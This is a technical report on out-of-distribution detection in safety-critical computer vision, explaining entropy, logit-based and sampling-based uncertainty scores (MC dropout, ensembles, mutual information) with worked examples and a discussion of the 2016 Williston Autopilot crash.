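# Out-of-distribution detection in safety-critical vision: entropy and sampling-based scores and how they are evaluated

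## What an unfamiliar input is, and why a vision system must notice it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. In computer vision it matters most where a wrong label can injure somebody, as in a car that steers by camera or software that outlines organs on a medical scan. The networks in such systems usually assign labels from a fixed list of categories, and they still do so when the image contains something not on the list. An OOD detector adds a score to the prediction, which should be high when the input is unfamiliar. Two common families of scores are based on the network's class probabilities. Entropy scores measure how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes, and sampling-based scores measure how much several randomised predictions for the same image disagree.

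### From image to label

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list of classes. For road scenes, the usual training set is Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from European cities. Its standard evaluation uses 19 classes, including road, car and person. A medical segmentation network uses a shorter list, such as one organ, one kind of tumour and background.

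Most segmentation networks have two halves, as Blum, Sarlin and colleagues explain in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019). An encoder shrinks the image to a coarse grid of features, and a decoder enlarges that grid again to the resolution of the image. At the end, each pixel has a row of raw scores, one per class. The softmax function turns the row into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that for a class *c* with raw score $f_c$

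$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}.$$

If a toy network with three classes gives a pixel raw scores of 5 for road, 3 for pavement and 1 for car, softmax converts them to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the network labels the pixel "road".

If all three scores drop by ten, to −5, −7 and −9, the probabilities stay the same, with "road" still at 86.7%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If low raw scores meant that no class fitted the pixel well, the softmax would discard that information. The probabilities have to sum to one over the listed classes, and the list has no entry for "none of these". Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for finding unknown objects on roads, add that networks trained on closed lists of classes tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar objects too. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties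 Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, caution that a vector of scores that sums to one does not necessarily capture what the model is unsure of.

In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) trained networks on Cityscapes and applied them to other data, including an image from Lost and Found, a dataset of road hazards recorded in Germany with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. The image shows two storage crates in the roadway. The network labelled almost all of their pixels as road, so a route planner that used only the labels would treat that stretch as clear. However, a very simple score, which flags pixels whose largest softmax probability is low, picked out both crates clearly.

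Networks sometimes mislabel unfamiliar objects. Blum and colleagues show an image in which a state-of-the-art network labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence. Angus and colleagues tested two networks on an auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi that Cityscapes has no class for. In one image, both networks gave different parts of the vehicle different classes.

### Four situations

A pixel is in-distribution (ID), or known, if it belongs to a class on the training list. It is out-of-distribution, also called novel or anomalous, if it belongs to an object that fits none of those classes. Together with the network's output this gives four situations:

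- A known pixel with the correct label, such as asphalt labelled "road".
- A known pixel with the wrong label. In one of Kendall and Gal's street scenes the network failed to segment a footpath, although footpaths were in its training data. The usual name for this is a misclassified known pixel.
- A novel pixel with some doubt attached, meaning that the probabilities are spread over several classes. The crates are an example.
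- A novel pixel labelled with confidence, meaning that one class takes nearly all the probability. The tiger is an example.

A novel pixel has no correct label, so the network can only respond well by being uncertain. If it is confident instead, a score computed from its probabilities gives no sign that the pixel is novel. In another of Angus and colleagues' images, both networks labelled the whole auto-rickshaw a car, and its entropy score was close to that of the real cars around it. Angus and colleagues consider this a general weakness of the detectors, which inherit the network's misplaced confidence.

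How bad the mistake is depends on what the object is mistaken for, as well as on the system's confidence. A planner will probably still keep its distance from a rickshaw misclassified as a car, but it will not keep its distance from a crate misclassified as road.

Uncertainty scores can also be high when nothing in the image is novel. Angus and colleagues found high scores at the far end of an ordinary road, on the shaded side of a street and along the borders between classes. Some of those pixels are labelled correctly and others are not, and misclassified pixels from known classes often have scores similar to those of novel pixels.

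### New objects and new appearances

An input can be unfamiliar in two ways. It may show an object whose class was not among the training classes, which is class novelty. Or it may show a familiar object, such as a car, in fog, at night, through a different camera or in a different country. This is covariate shift, in which the appearance of the input changes but the correct labels do not.

Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a new colour does not qualify. Blum and colleagues test this distinction by adding synthetic fog to the known pixels of some images in one of their test sets. The fog makes a street look unusual but adds no novel objects, so a detector that reacts to any unusual appearance will raise false alarms there.

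The same difficulty arises with real data. The India Driving Dataset uses the Cityscapes classes and adds one, the auto-rickshaw. Angus and colleagues computed the average entropy score for each shared class and found generally higher values on the Indian images than on Cityscapes, which they attributed to differences in buildings and road infrastructure. They described these instances as tending to be out of distribution. This report uses the term more narrowly, so a road is not out of distribution merely because it is in India. For their evaluation, they kept only cars as the known class and auto-rickshaws as the novel one.

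Covariate shift is different from novelty but no less dangerous. A network may well mislabel a pedestrian in heavy snow. The remedies differ, because more training images of snow would help with the pedestrian but not with a novel object such as a tiger.

The line between known and new classes is sometimes blurred. Chan and colleagues give the example of cars, vans and rickshaws, where there is no sharp point at which a vehicle stops being a car. Whether a class is new also depends on which classes the network was trained on. An auto-rickshaw is new to a network trained on Cityscapes but not to one trained with the Indian labels.

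Annotators have had trouble deciding what counts as unfamiliar. The original Lost and Found labels count children as anomalies and other humans as normal, although children also appear in Cityscapes. Blum et al. and Chan et al. both removed the images of children and bicycles when they reused the data. If a child sits on a toy car in the road, the child belongs to a known class, but the toy car arguably doesn't, unless "car" is defined very broadly. The boundary between the two covers only a handful of pixels. A flooded street is also hard to classify. Angus et al. found one that the network labelled "road" with a low OOD score, and it could be described either as a road with a changed surface or as water where a road ought to be.

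Chan and colleagues add a second task, obstacle segmentation, which means finding anything on the road that a car should not drive over, whether or not its class is known. This is often the more useful task for driving, but it does not address how to tell when the network has mislabeled an object, which matters to anyone who relies on the labels.

### What a monitor is for

A runtime monitor computes such a score while the system is working and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. In driving, the score has to be local. The average labelled obstacle in the Lost and Found test images covers 0.08% of the picture, according to Chan and colleagues, so a single score for the whole image would be of little use to a planner. A map of flagged pixels can show where the unknown object is.

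The right response to a flagged input depends on the system. Angus and colleagues suggest that a planner could proceed with caution or hand control to a safety driver, depending on where the unknown object lies. They also suggest using the flags offline to select images with unknown objects for people to label. In a hospital, a monitor could reject a network's contour of an organ and ask a clinician to redraw it.

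These uses can tolerate very different error rates. A false alarm in a labelling queue wastes a few minutes of an annotator's time. In a clinic it takes up a specialist's time, and people will start to ignore the alarms if there are too many. On a motorway, a false alarm that triggers the brakes is itself a hazard. A score good enough for sorting images may be far from good enough for braking. Calling a detector "safe" makes little sense without naming the action it controls.

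### The crash near Williston

Kendall and Gal open their paper with a fatal accident. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, struck the side of a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Kendall and Gal write that the perception system confused the white side of the trailer with bright sky, and that a system able to assign high uncertainty to this error would likely have avoided the disaster. They add in their conclusion that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted it.

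The account that the trailer was not distinguished from the sky dates back at least to Tesla's statement of June 2016, issued before the investigations had finished. The Next Web (2016) quotes Tesla as saying that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer "against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) says the camera failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky.

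Two US federal agencies then examined the crash, and both emphasized other factors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The report gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. It also found that the system's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage for long periods. The board concluded that the perception system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing the car's path.

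Kendall and Gal cite a report on the accident by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. According to that report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the camera system classified targets using a large dataset of images of vehicles from behind, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. On a test track, neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes used for comparison responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path.

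The trailer somewhat resembled a novel input, since the camera system had no category for it, but an uncertainty score would not necessarily have saved the driver. Automatic braking in that car required the camera and the radar to agree on an object, and NHTSA notes that manufacturers design such systems to avoid braking for false alarms. A flag from the camera alone would have needed another way to trigger the brakes. The images that investigators recovered from the car do not show the crash, so nobody can test whether an uncertainty estimate would have singled out the trailer. Kendall and Gal leave a real-time method for estimating the relevant kind of uncertainty to future research.

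Handing control to the driver might not have worked either. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. The accident is a fair reason to want better monitors, but it doesn't show that any particular score works.

### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

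Kendall and Gal divide uncertainty into two kinds, and most later work on these scores uses their terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. The image doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, because the sensor is noisy, a pixel lies on the edge between two objects, or a figure is too far away to make out. Collecting more training images of the same quality does not reduce it. In their street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty was high along object boundaries and for distant objects.

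Epistemic uncertainty arises where the training data do not determine the answer. Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same data about equally well yet give different answers on some inputs. More data of the right sort should remove this uncertainty. When Kendall and Gal trained networks to estimate depth from single photographs, epistemic uncertainty was larger for things that were rare in the training set, including people. In the street scene with the missed footpath, epistemic uncertainty also rose, while aleatoric uncertainty did not.

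From this they argue that epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs unlike the training data, but aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot. According to Blum and colleagues, Malinin and Gales propose instead that both kinds are meaningful only for inputs that match the training distribution, and that novel inputs call for a third kind, "distributional" uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also disputes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce.

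The tiger illustrates the reasoning behind sampling. One network labelled it "person" with high confidence. Another network, just as accurate on ordinary streets, might have labelled it "car" with equal confidence, because the training data doesn't determine how either should label a tiger. A single prediction cannot reveal such a disagreement. Two networks trained on the same streets might also make the same mistake, so whether they disagree has to be tested.

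## Predictive entropy from a single prediction

Comparing several predictions takes extra computation, so it is worth knowing first how much a single one can reveal. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, turns the spread of its softmax probabilities into a number. For a pixel with *K* classes and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c .$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log *K*, when each of the *K* classes has probability 1/*K*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Dividing by log *K* gives a normalised entropy, which lies between 0 and 1 for any number of classes. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) flags a pixel as OOD when its normalised entropy reaches a threshold *t*, and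 treats each connected patch of flagged pixels as one suspected object. If a pixel has several predictions, the same formula applies to their average.

Entropy *H* is easier to picture as *e* to the power *H*, the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy. If the prediction for a pixel has an entropy of 0.693 nats, it is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely classes.

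### Three pixels and a threshold

For the 19 Cityscapes classes, the maximum entropy is log 19, or 2.944 nats. The three pixels below have invented probabilities. One lies on the border between a car and the road, another has a most likely class with a low probability and no other class that stands out, and the third belongs to a crate that the network labels "road".

| Pixel | Probabilities | Largest probability | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Equally likely classes |
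|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 0.5 car, 0.5 road | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.235 | 2.0 |
| Weak favourite | 0.5 for one class, the rest spread evenly over 18 | 0.50 | 2.138 | 0.726 | 8.5 |
| Crate | 0.98 road, the rest spread evenly over 18 | 0.98 | 0.156 | 0.053 | 1.2 |

A simpler score is the largest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline for detecting both wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs, which are suspected when the score is low. The border pixel and the pixel with a weak favourite both score 0.5, although their entropies differ by a factor of three. This difference favours entropy for street images, which contain many borders between two classes, provided that the network spreads its probability over many classes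 when it sees a novel object.

Entropy and maximum softmax probability often give similar results in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a detector based on how far the softmax distribution diverges from a uniform one. Measured in the usual direction, that divergence equals log *K* minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order. The detector's results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability. When one class dominates, entropy can vary little for a given maximum probability. For example, with a top probability of 0.98 and 19 classes, it must lie between 0.098 and 0.156 nats.

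Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk illustrate their method with a threshold of 0.7. With 19 classes, this corresponds to 2.06 nats, the entropy of about eight equally likely classes, which is high for a single pixel. A pixel cannot reach the threshold if its top class has more than about 53% of the probability, however the rest is distributed. The border therefore raises no alarm, as it should, but the method also misses the crate.

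Flagging the crate requires a threshold of 0.053 or lower, which would also flag the border, since its score is 0.235. A lot of ordinary street would trigger an alarm too. For example, a pixel with 96% probability for road and 4% for pavement has a normalised entropy of 0.057. This simple score did find the two crates in the Lost and Found image, because their top probabilities were low.

A threshold that suits one network may also be useless for another. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) applied several pretrained networks to Cityscapes images. DRN and SegFormer networks gave most pixels very low entropy, while OneFormer gave much of the image fairly high entropy. The scale also varied between images for the same network, so Some and Namboodiri set a separate threshold for each image. They wanted to find misclassified pixels rather than novel objects,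 and the highest entropies matched the misclassified pixels well.

### Why an unfamiliar input should have high entropy

The usual argument for entropy is that an unfamiliar object lacks the learned features that distinguish the training classes, so no class should get a raw score well above the rest. The softmax probabilities then spread over several classes, which means high entropy. The last two steps follow mathematically. A useful detector also needs familiar pixels to have low entropy, but the border pixel shows that they don't always have it.

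The step from missing features to similar raw scores is doubtful. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over all training pixels of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the pixel's correct class. A crate that appears in none of the training images adds nothing to this sum, so two networks can have identical losses and give completely different probabilities for the crate. If a network spreads its probability across the classes for unfamiliar objects, this is a side effect of learning to classify the training pixels.

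This side effect is fairly common. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that scores taken directly from the softmax achieve an AUROC of 75% to 99% in tests on whole images. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

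The first of their two explanations is that a deep network works like a filter, keeping the features that separate its classes and discarding the rest. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of those features, so the values in the network's last hidden layer tend to be smaller or to occur in unusual combinations. Apart from a small constant, each raw score is a weighted sum of those values, so halving them roughly halves every raw score. In the earlier toy example, halving the raw scores from 5, 3 and 1 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 lowers the top probability from 87% to 67% and raises the entropy from 0.44 to 0.83 nats.

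The other explanation is how the last layer divides up the space of these hidden values. A softmax score flags an input only if the input falls closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all the training data do. Trained networks tend to space their classes evenly around the origin, which leaves a comparatively large region near the boundaries. To test whether this matters, Pearce and colleagues froze the last layer of a small network in various arrangements and trained the rest on three classes of handwritten digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the evenly spaced version and the freely trained one had a high AUROC for telling pictures of clothing from digits.

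Softmax scores can help detect out-of-distribution inputs even when the network gives those inputs high probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average top probability of 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits generally scored even higher. Softmax scores are therefore better for ranking inputs than for estimating how likely the network is to be right.

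It is unclear how much of this applies to street scenes. Pearce and colleagues used standard image sets with little aleatoric uncertainty, whereas a street photograph has ambiguous pixels along every object border. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes an experiment on data with considerable aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, in which softmax entropy took arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs and failed to separate them from familiar ones.

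### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for many networks the argument must fail somewhere. Its theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, and the networks may also include convolutions, residual connections and the common kinds of pooling. For almost any input *x* and any level of confidence below 100%, there is a factor α such that the network gives some class at least that much confidence on the scaled input α*x*. As α goes to infinity, the confidence goes to 100%, so the entropy goes to zero.

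The proof is short. A ReLU network cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying *x* by a growing α traces a straight line away from the origin. A line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on the raw score of class *k* is

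$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k ,$$

where the slope $s_k$ depends on the class and on the direction of *x*. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Suppose two classes have slopes of 1.0 and 0.9 and equal constants. At α = 10 the leader has 73% of the probability, and at α = 100 it has 99.995%.

The theorem requires that no two classes have exactly the same linear weights within a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. The phrase "almost any" excludes only directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all raw scores by a constant before the softmax, doesn't help because the lead still grows without limit.

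Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, an older design, approach maximum entropy far from the training examples, where ReLU networks lose entropy. The raw scores of a radial basis function network are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. At large distances all the scores approach zero, and the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. The softmax is therefore not the cause of the low entropy in ReLU networks.

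The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1, and multiplying an image by 100 takes it out of that range. A crate on the road is unfamiliar because of what it is, and its pixel values fall within the same range as those of a car.

They did find that the same construction can make a network nearly certain about a noise image whose pixel values are within the valid range. They took images of random noise and looked for the smallest scaling factor that raised the confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they brought the scaled images back into the valid range, over 98% still got more than 95% confidence from these networks.

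Results on real photographs were less alarming than on those artificial images. The CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 95% on its own test images and 74% to 80% on four other sets of real images. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, as the argument for entropy predicts, but not enough to separate the two groups cleanly. Pearce and colleagues attribute more of the failures in their own experiments to overlap, where an unfamiliar image produces hidden values like those of a training class, than to excessive confidence far from the data. Overlap seems the more relevant problem for road scenes. A crate that produces much the same hidden values as asphalt will get asphalt's probabilities, and no formula applied to those probabilities can distinguish the two.

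### Scores that keep the size of the raw outputs

Entropy and the maximum softmax probability do not depend on the overall level of the raw scores, also known as logits, so subtracting ten from every logit in the earlier toy example changes neither measure. Two popular detectors use the logits directly.

The max-logit score is the negative of the largest logit, so higher values mean a less familiar image. In that example, it rises from −5 to 5. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because softmax confidence works poorly when many classes look alike. A classifier with a thousand classes may divide its probability among several similar ones because the exact class is hard to determine, which lowers the top probability even though the image is familiar. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, switching to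 the largest logit raised the average AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2%. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%.

The energy score takes all the logits into account. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c / T},$$

where *T* is a temperature, normally 1. At that setting it is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes. The largest logit dominates the sum, so energy usually stays close to the max-logit score. In the toy example it rises from −5.14 to 4.86.

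Liu and colleagues also derive what goes wrong with the maximum softmax probability. At *T* = 1 its logarithm is the energy plus the largest logit:

$$\log \max_c p_c = E + \max_c f_c .$$

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel and some of the signal is lost. In one example, a familiar and an unfamiliar image have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are almost impossible to tell apart, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

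Across six unfamiliar datasets, the gain from using energy instead of softmax confidence depended on how Liu and colleagues measured it. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 51% with softmax confidence to 33% with energy. AUROC rose by only one point on average, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and fell on two of the datasets, including the one that supplied the unfamiliar image in their example.

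Their theoretical argument is that training lowers energy on familiar data because it raises the logit of the correct class. This is plausible, but the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, since adding the same number to every logit of an input changes its energy but not its loss. The loss also has no term that would keep energy high for an unfamiliar object such as a crate. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also applies to energy, because the largest logit can grow without limit as α grows. The energy then falls towards minus infinity, as if the input were extremely familiar.

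Logits are most promising at the border between a car and the road. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that classes may "hand off" there, with one logit rising as another falls, so that the largest stays about the same. Suppose a border pixel has logits of 10 for car and 10 for road, and zero for every other class. Its probability is split evenly between car and road, but its largest logit is as high as that of a plain road pixel with a logit of 10. Suppose also that the crate has a logit of 6.8 for road and zero for every other class, which gives road the 98% probability in the table. Max-logit and energy both rank the crate as less familiar than the border pixel, so a threshold can now flag the crate without flagging the border pixel.

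But the same 98% could come from a logit of 12 for road and 5.2 for every other class, and then both scores would rank the crate as more familiar than the border. The probabilities are the same in both versions, so whether logits help depends on how large they are on novel objects, which only testing can establish. In street scenes, Hendrycks and colleagues found that max-logit still raised many false alarms along borders, though fewer than the maximum softmax probability.

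### A cheap score that remains in use

Entropy's main practical advantage is that it requires little extra computation or data. It needs no retraining, no examples of unknown objects and no second run of the network, because it uses probabilities the network already produces. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing time on road scenes recorded with LiDAR, a laser scanner, where a network labels points in space instead of pixels. Computing the entropy took 0.10 to 0.19 milliseconds per frame, compared with 51 to 180 milliseconds for the segmentation networks themselves. The maximum softmax probability, max-logit and energy scores were about as fast, so speed is no reason to choose among these four.

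All four are still standard points of comparison. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) uses them as baselines for finding obstacles in video, and according to *VOLTA* (2026), the maximum softmax probability is still a reference point. Some newer methods build on them. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) combines energy with a score based on the geometry of the network's features, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes a variant of max-logit that normalises the logits.

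Entropy can still outperform the logit scores. Yan and colleagues applied all four scores to five segmentation networks, and entropy had a higher AUROC than both max-logit and energy on four of them. The widest gap was on LCPS-lidar, where entropy reached 80% and the two logit scores reached 46% and 47%, slightly worse than guessing. On the remaining network, P3Former, max-logit and energy did better than entropy, but all four scores were below 40%, so they usually ranked known points as more anomalous than novel ones.

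## Disagreement among stochastic samples

Sampling-based scores need several predictions for the same image, because a single prediction cannot show whether an equally accurate network would disagree with it. Each prediction, called a sample, contains a probability for every class at every pixel. The methods differ mainly in what they vary from one sample to the next.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any few of them. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off, and the network then gives the same output every time it sees the same image. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves it on:

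1. Run the image through the network with a random selection of units switched off.
2. Apply the softmax at every pixel to get a map of probabilities.
3. Repeat with a new random selection until there are *T* maps.
4. Average the maps, and label each pixel with the class that has the highest average probability.
5. Compute an uncertainty score from the average or from the differences between the maps.

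*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gives the theoretical case for this procedure. In Bayesian statistics, the training data turn an initial distribution over the network's weights into a posterior, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is given the data. An ideal prediction would average over the posterior, but this average is infeasible to compute for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani show that ordinary dropout training fits a simpler distribution, in which random columns of each weight matrix are zero, to the posterior of a related model called a deep Gaussian process. Each run with dropout switched on therefore samples weights from the simpler distribution. The method also works on existing networks that were trained with dropout.

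Their proof assumes dropout before every layer of weights, a condition large segmentation networks rarely meet. In *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti and Gal (2018) adapted DeepLab-v3+, a leading segmentation network at the time. Dropout after every convolutional layer made training prohibitively slow, so they used only four dropout layers in their version, Bayesian DeepLab. All four are in the middle of the network, and each switches off units with a probability of 0.5. The rest of the weights stay fixed from one sample to the next, so the approximation is rougher than the one the theory describes.

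### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble gets its samples from several networks that share one architecture but are trained from different random starting weights. Each network runs once on the image, and the ensemble averages their probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks.

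The recipe also says that the training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Cross-entropy is one such loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also examine adversarial training as part of the recipe, which adds examples altered slightly to increase the loss.

All MC dropout samples share one set of learned weights and differ only in which units are dropped. Ensemble members can differ in every weight, so they can disagree more about an image of a tiger. Training an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute as training a single network, whereas MC dropout requires training only one.

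### Monte Carlo stochastic depth

A recent variant switches off whole blocks of layers. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and passes on the sum. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, randomly skip some of these corrections on each run. If block *l* survives with probability $q_l$, its output is

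$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{b_l}{q_l} F_l(x_l),$$

where $b_l$ is 1 if the block survives and 0 if it does not. A skipped block simply passes on its input. Dividing by $q_l$ keeps the average output of the block unchanged: if a block survives 80% of the time, its correction counts 1.25 times whenever it is present. A network with 20 such blocks contains about a million possible sub-networks, and each run picks one of them.

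The method needs residual connections, because without them a skipped block would pass nothing on. The networks also need training with random skipping switched on, so Müller and colleagues trained pretrained networks further in this way. With too little of this training, the networks could tolerate a skip rate of only about 1%. The link to Bayesian theory is again approximate, because one term in the derivation, a distance between a discrete and a continuous distribution, is ill-posed. Müller and colleagues replace it with a standard penalty on large weights.

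Müller and colleagues tested stochastic depth on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. On YOLOv8x, MC dropout gave slightly better detection accuracy (a mean average precision of 0.505 against 0.496), but stochastic depth had a lower calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right (0.035 against 0.060). On Faster R-CNN, another detector, MC dropout was better calibrated. The configurations also differed in drop rate, layers affected and confidence threshold, so the sampling method alone does not explain the differences. Müller and colleagues credit Yao and colleagues with trying the idea earlier on semantic segmentation.

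### Splitting the entropy in two

Whatever the method, each pixel ends up with *T* rows of probabilities. Let $p_{t,c}$ be the probability of class *c* in sample *t*, and let $\bar p_c$ be its average over the samples. Predictive entropy is the entropy of this average, $H(\bar p)$. Expected entropy reverses the order, taking the entropy of each sample first and then the average of the results. The difference between the two is the mutual information (MI):

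$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t).$$

To see why this difference measures disagreement, start from $H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$. Replace the first $\bar p_c$ with the average it stands for, and write $\log \bar p_c$ as $\log p_{t,c} - \log (p_{t,c}/\bar p_c)$. This gives

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,c} p_{t,c}\log p_{t,c}}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,c} p_{t,c}\log\frac{p_{t,c}}{\bar p_c}}_{\text{MI}} .$$

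In the last term, the sum over classes is each sample's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This divergence is never negative and is zero only if the sample equals the average, so MI is zero exactly when all the samples are identical. Mukhoti and Gal point out that a network without randomness always has an MI of zero. The MI formula in Blum and colleagues' paper has a sign error and adds the two entropies instead of subtracting one from the other.

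The name comes from information theory. Suppose we pick a sample at random and draw a label from its probabilities. MI is how much knowing which sample we picked would reduce the uncertainty about the label. Because the samples represent different plausible weights, researchers interpret MI as epistemic uncertainty and expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty.

Mukhoti and Gal's maps of Cityscapes images are consistent with this interpretation. Predictive entropy was high along the edges of pedestrians and cars, where labels are often noisy, while mutual information was high inside objects that confused the network, such as the bonnet of the Mercedes at the bottom of each image.

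### Two simpler measures of spread

The sum of variances adds up how much each class probability varies across the samples:

$$V = \sum_c \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_{t,c} - \bar p_c)^2 .$$

The sum of variances usually rises and falls with MI but gives less weight to differences between samples at probabilities near 0 and 1. If two samples give road a probability of 100% and 90%, and car the rest, the sum of variances is 0.005, the same as if they gave road 55% and 45%. MI is 0.036 nats in the first case and 0.005 nats in the second.

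The variation ratio is the share of samples whose top class differs from the most common top class. If road is the top class in seven of ten samples, the variation ratio is 0.3. This is easy to explain to a safety engineer, but it is unreliable at borders between classes because it ignores how close the class probabilities are. If half the samples give car 51% and the other half give it 49%, with road taking the rest, the variation ratio is 0.5, the highest value possible for two classes, even though MI is only 0.0002 nats.

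### Four pixels with four samples each

The samples in this table are invented. The crate is the one from the earlier entropy example. The entropies and MI are in nats.

| Pixel | Four samples | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | MI | Sum of variances | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border between car and road | All give 50% car, 50% road | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | Undefined (tie) |
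| Novel object | Two give 100% road, two give 100% car | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Known person in a rare pose | Two give 100% person, two give 100% rider | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crate | All give 98% road | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy cannot separate the border from the novel object, because the average prediction is evenly split in both cases. Mutual information (MI) can, because it measures how much the samples disagree. Every sample is evenly split at the border pixel, whereas each sample makes a confident prediction for the novel object and half of them contradict the other half. This is the main argument for sampling, since street scenes contain many borders.

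The person in a rare pose gets the same values as the novel object in every column. "Person" and "rider" are both Cityscapes classes, so this pixel has a correct label, but half of the samples get it wrong. More training images of people in that pose would probably resolve the disagreement, which is epistemic uncertainty even though the pixel is not out of distribution. Any score that treats all classes alike must give the two pixels the same value, so changing the formula would not help.

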